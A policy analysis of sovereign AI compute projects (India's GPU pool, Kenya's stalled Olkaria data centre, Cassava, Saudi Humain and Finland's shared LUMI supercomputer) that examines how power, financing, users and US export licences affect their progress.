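In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that start-ups were waiting three to four months for chips. The payments company Juspay had been told to expect a wait of three to six months.

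Both reports can be true, because the idle chips may not suit the companies waiting for access. A robotics firm may need a chip in its own workshop. Juspay wants to run open models on machines it controls so that its costs don't rise with every query. A cloud consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) complains of a seven-day limit on leases, which is awkward for long training runs and worse for companies that have to serve customers every day. He says more than 60 percent of the start-ups asking for access want chips for inference.

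The application rules also keep people out. Researchers need an h-index of at least five, meaning five papers with at least five citations each. Requests under 5,000 chip-hours get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews anything larger. The automatic limit is still generous for small jobs, as the health ministry in the earlier example could train its model about 100 times within it.

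The government plans two remedies. One is to encourage providers to sell chip-hours abroad at commercial rates, though the US limits on Chinese customers would still apply. The other is to buy five years of use of the next 10,000 chips and hand out the time as people apply. Buying every hour at ₹115 would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the programme's budget. The providers would have a secure income, but taxpayers would pay for any unused hours.

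The Takshashila Institution would rather users got vouchers for any cloud with open technical standards. Vouchers would probably give more people access to compute sooner, but they could also send much of the subsidy to Amazon and Microsoft. A government that wants domestic ownership would therefore have to limit which clouds could accept the vouchers.

India's government has also ordered its own system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for its data centre in Delhi. If that speed is for 16-bit calculations, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

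### The data centre Kenya didn't get

In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced plans to invest at least $1 billion in a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, Kenya, to support a new Microsoft cloud region for East Africa. allAfrica reported in 2026 that the project had not proceeded, but other outlets have left open the possibility of a revival. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) refers to the "suspension" of a flagship Kenyan project, and Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) calls the Olkaria project Microsoft's most stalled in Africa.

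Kenya produces about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak times, according to Sandy Okoth of the country's investment agency. The 600 megawatts left over could have supplied the 100-megawatt first stage, but not the full gigawatt. Okoth also said the project would have used more than half the country's power, but by his figures it would have used a third. Even the first stage was ambitious, since a 2025 industry report estimated that all the working data centres in East Africa used just 30 megawatts.

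The announced investment was also small for the size of the plan. At the earlier figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion would pay for only about 20 megawatts of AI computing. The first stage may have included a lot of ordinary cloud equipment, which is cheaper, but the later stages would have needed far more money than was announced.

That helps explain why G42 reportedly wanted state guarantees for the full expansion, despite the risk to taxpayers. An investor can reasonably ask for some protection when the state controls the grid and nobody knows how many local customers will come. Okoth's is the only detailed public account of the talks, so it is hard to judge how much G42 asked for or whether it would have settled for less.

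Kenya instead offered to reform its electricity market. It would charge large users less at off-peak times and let them buy directly from private power companies over the state's lines. These changes could make power cheaper and easier to get, but they wouldn't bring in customers for the compute. A smaller guarantee might have done more, such as a promise to buy a fixed number of chip-hours from the first stage for hospitals and universities.

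*Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a later plan by another company, Amaco Energy Group, for a site that would generate all its own electricity. It is only a proposal, and the company would also need to find customers.

### Cassava's smaller start

Cassava Technologies, part of a telecoms group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, already owned data centres and fibre networks in Africa when it announced its AI plans with Nvidia in March 2025. It aimed to install 12,000 chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. By mid-2026 about 3,000 were reportedly running, all in South Africa. These chips are locally operated but not strictly domestically owned, because Cassava is a pan-African company.

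If Cassava's chips use about as much power as H100s, 3,000 of them need only 4 to 7 megawatts, including cooling. Cassava could put them in a building with an existing grid connection and find out how many customers it had before ordering more. That is much easier than building a 100-megawatt site.

Cassava has 3,000 chips, only a quarter of the number it planned. Without figures for how busy they are, it is impossible to tell whether the company is waiting for customers, money or hardware. Africa's high rental prices should at least help it find customers whose work has to stay on the continent.

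### Saudi ownership on American terms

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The fund could pay for them, but Humain couldn't import them without US permission.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to Humain and G42. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Humain can therefore own the chips, but to get more it has to satisfy the US government about how it protects them.

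The approval was small compared with Humain's plans. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 megawatts. In the same week, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. It would take around 250,000 chips to fill, so how quickly it fills depends heavily on further approvals. The existing approval also covers only purchases, so it is little evidence of how many chips are working.

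The Saudi project has xAI as a large customer for its computing power, which solves a problem that Kenya and India both have. But much of that capacity may serve an American company rather than Saudi start-ups or hospitals. A government that supports such a project to help local users should reserve some chip-hours for them in the contract.

### Sharing one machine between countries

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, shows how smaller countries can own a large machine together. The EU paid about half of the roughly €200 million cost, and 11 countries paid the rest. A joint European body owns the machine, and CSC, a Finnish public company, runs it. Researchers from across Europe share half the computing time, and the 11 countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid.

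Poland, Estonia, Czechia, Iceland and Switzerland are all members of LUMI. The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips each of them could import, but LUMI is in Finland, which was exempt from those limits. A shared machine in a country with easier access to chips can therefore reduce its members' need for licences. Southeast Asian countries might place a shared machine in the Philippines, which doesn't face the licence requirement that applies to Thailand or Malaysia. They would first have to ask BIS how it would treat a jointly owned buyer.

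CSC put LUMI in a former paper mill with a strong grid connection and plenty of hydropower, and the machine uses only about 7 megawatts. LUMI uses AMD chips, so many researchers had to adapt software they had written for Nvidia's. That took time, but it gave them some practice at using another supplier's chips.

LUMI would be harder to copy in a region without Europe's institutions. The EU already had a budget, common purchasing rules and a research network to carry the data. Most of LUMI's members also send their data abroad, so countries with strict data-localization laws would have to keep some work at home.

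### Why do some projects stall?

Power limits large projects much more than small ones. If the 38,231 chips in India's pool each used as much power as an H100, they would need roughly 50 to 90 megawatts in total, a small share of the country's existing 1,280 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Kenya's grid couldn't have supplied the full gigawatt, but it had enough spare power for the first stage, so electricity alone doesn't explain why that stage never started.

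Committed users seem to matter for projects of every size. LUMI's members had paid for their share of computing time before the machine opened and had researchers waiting to use it. India signed up providers first and looked for users afterwards, which left most of the chips idle. It could have avoided some of this by asking universities, ministries and start-ups to reserve time before each bidding round.

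Financing terms determine who loses money if users don't come. In India, private providers have carried most of that risk, but the new bidding terms would move it to the state. In Kenya, the two sides couldn't agree who should carry it. Cassava carries it alone, which gives the company a good reason to expand slowly.

US licences affect the pace in Saudi Arabia, but they don't explain the problems in India or Kenya, since neither country is in the groups that need a licence. The Indian model could be slower in a country like Thailand, where local buyers now need a licence, because each private provider would have to apply for one before joining the pool.

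Five projects are too few to rank these causes, especially as they differ in size, wealth and purpose. Kenya's was the largest relative to its grid and also had the hardest argument over money, so we cannot tell which problem would have stopped it by itself. India's next round will test financing better, because the rules will change while the country and many of the providers stay the same. If the state buys the hours and most still go unused, the main problem is probably access or demand rather than the providers' finances.
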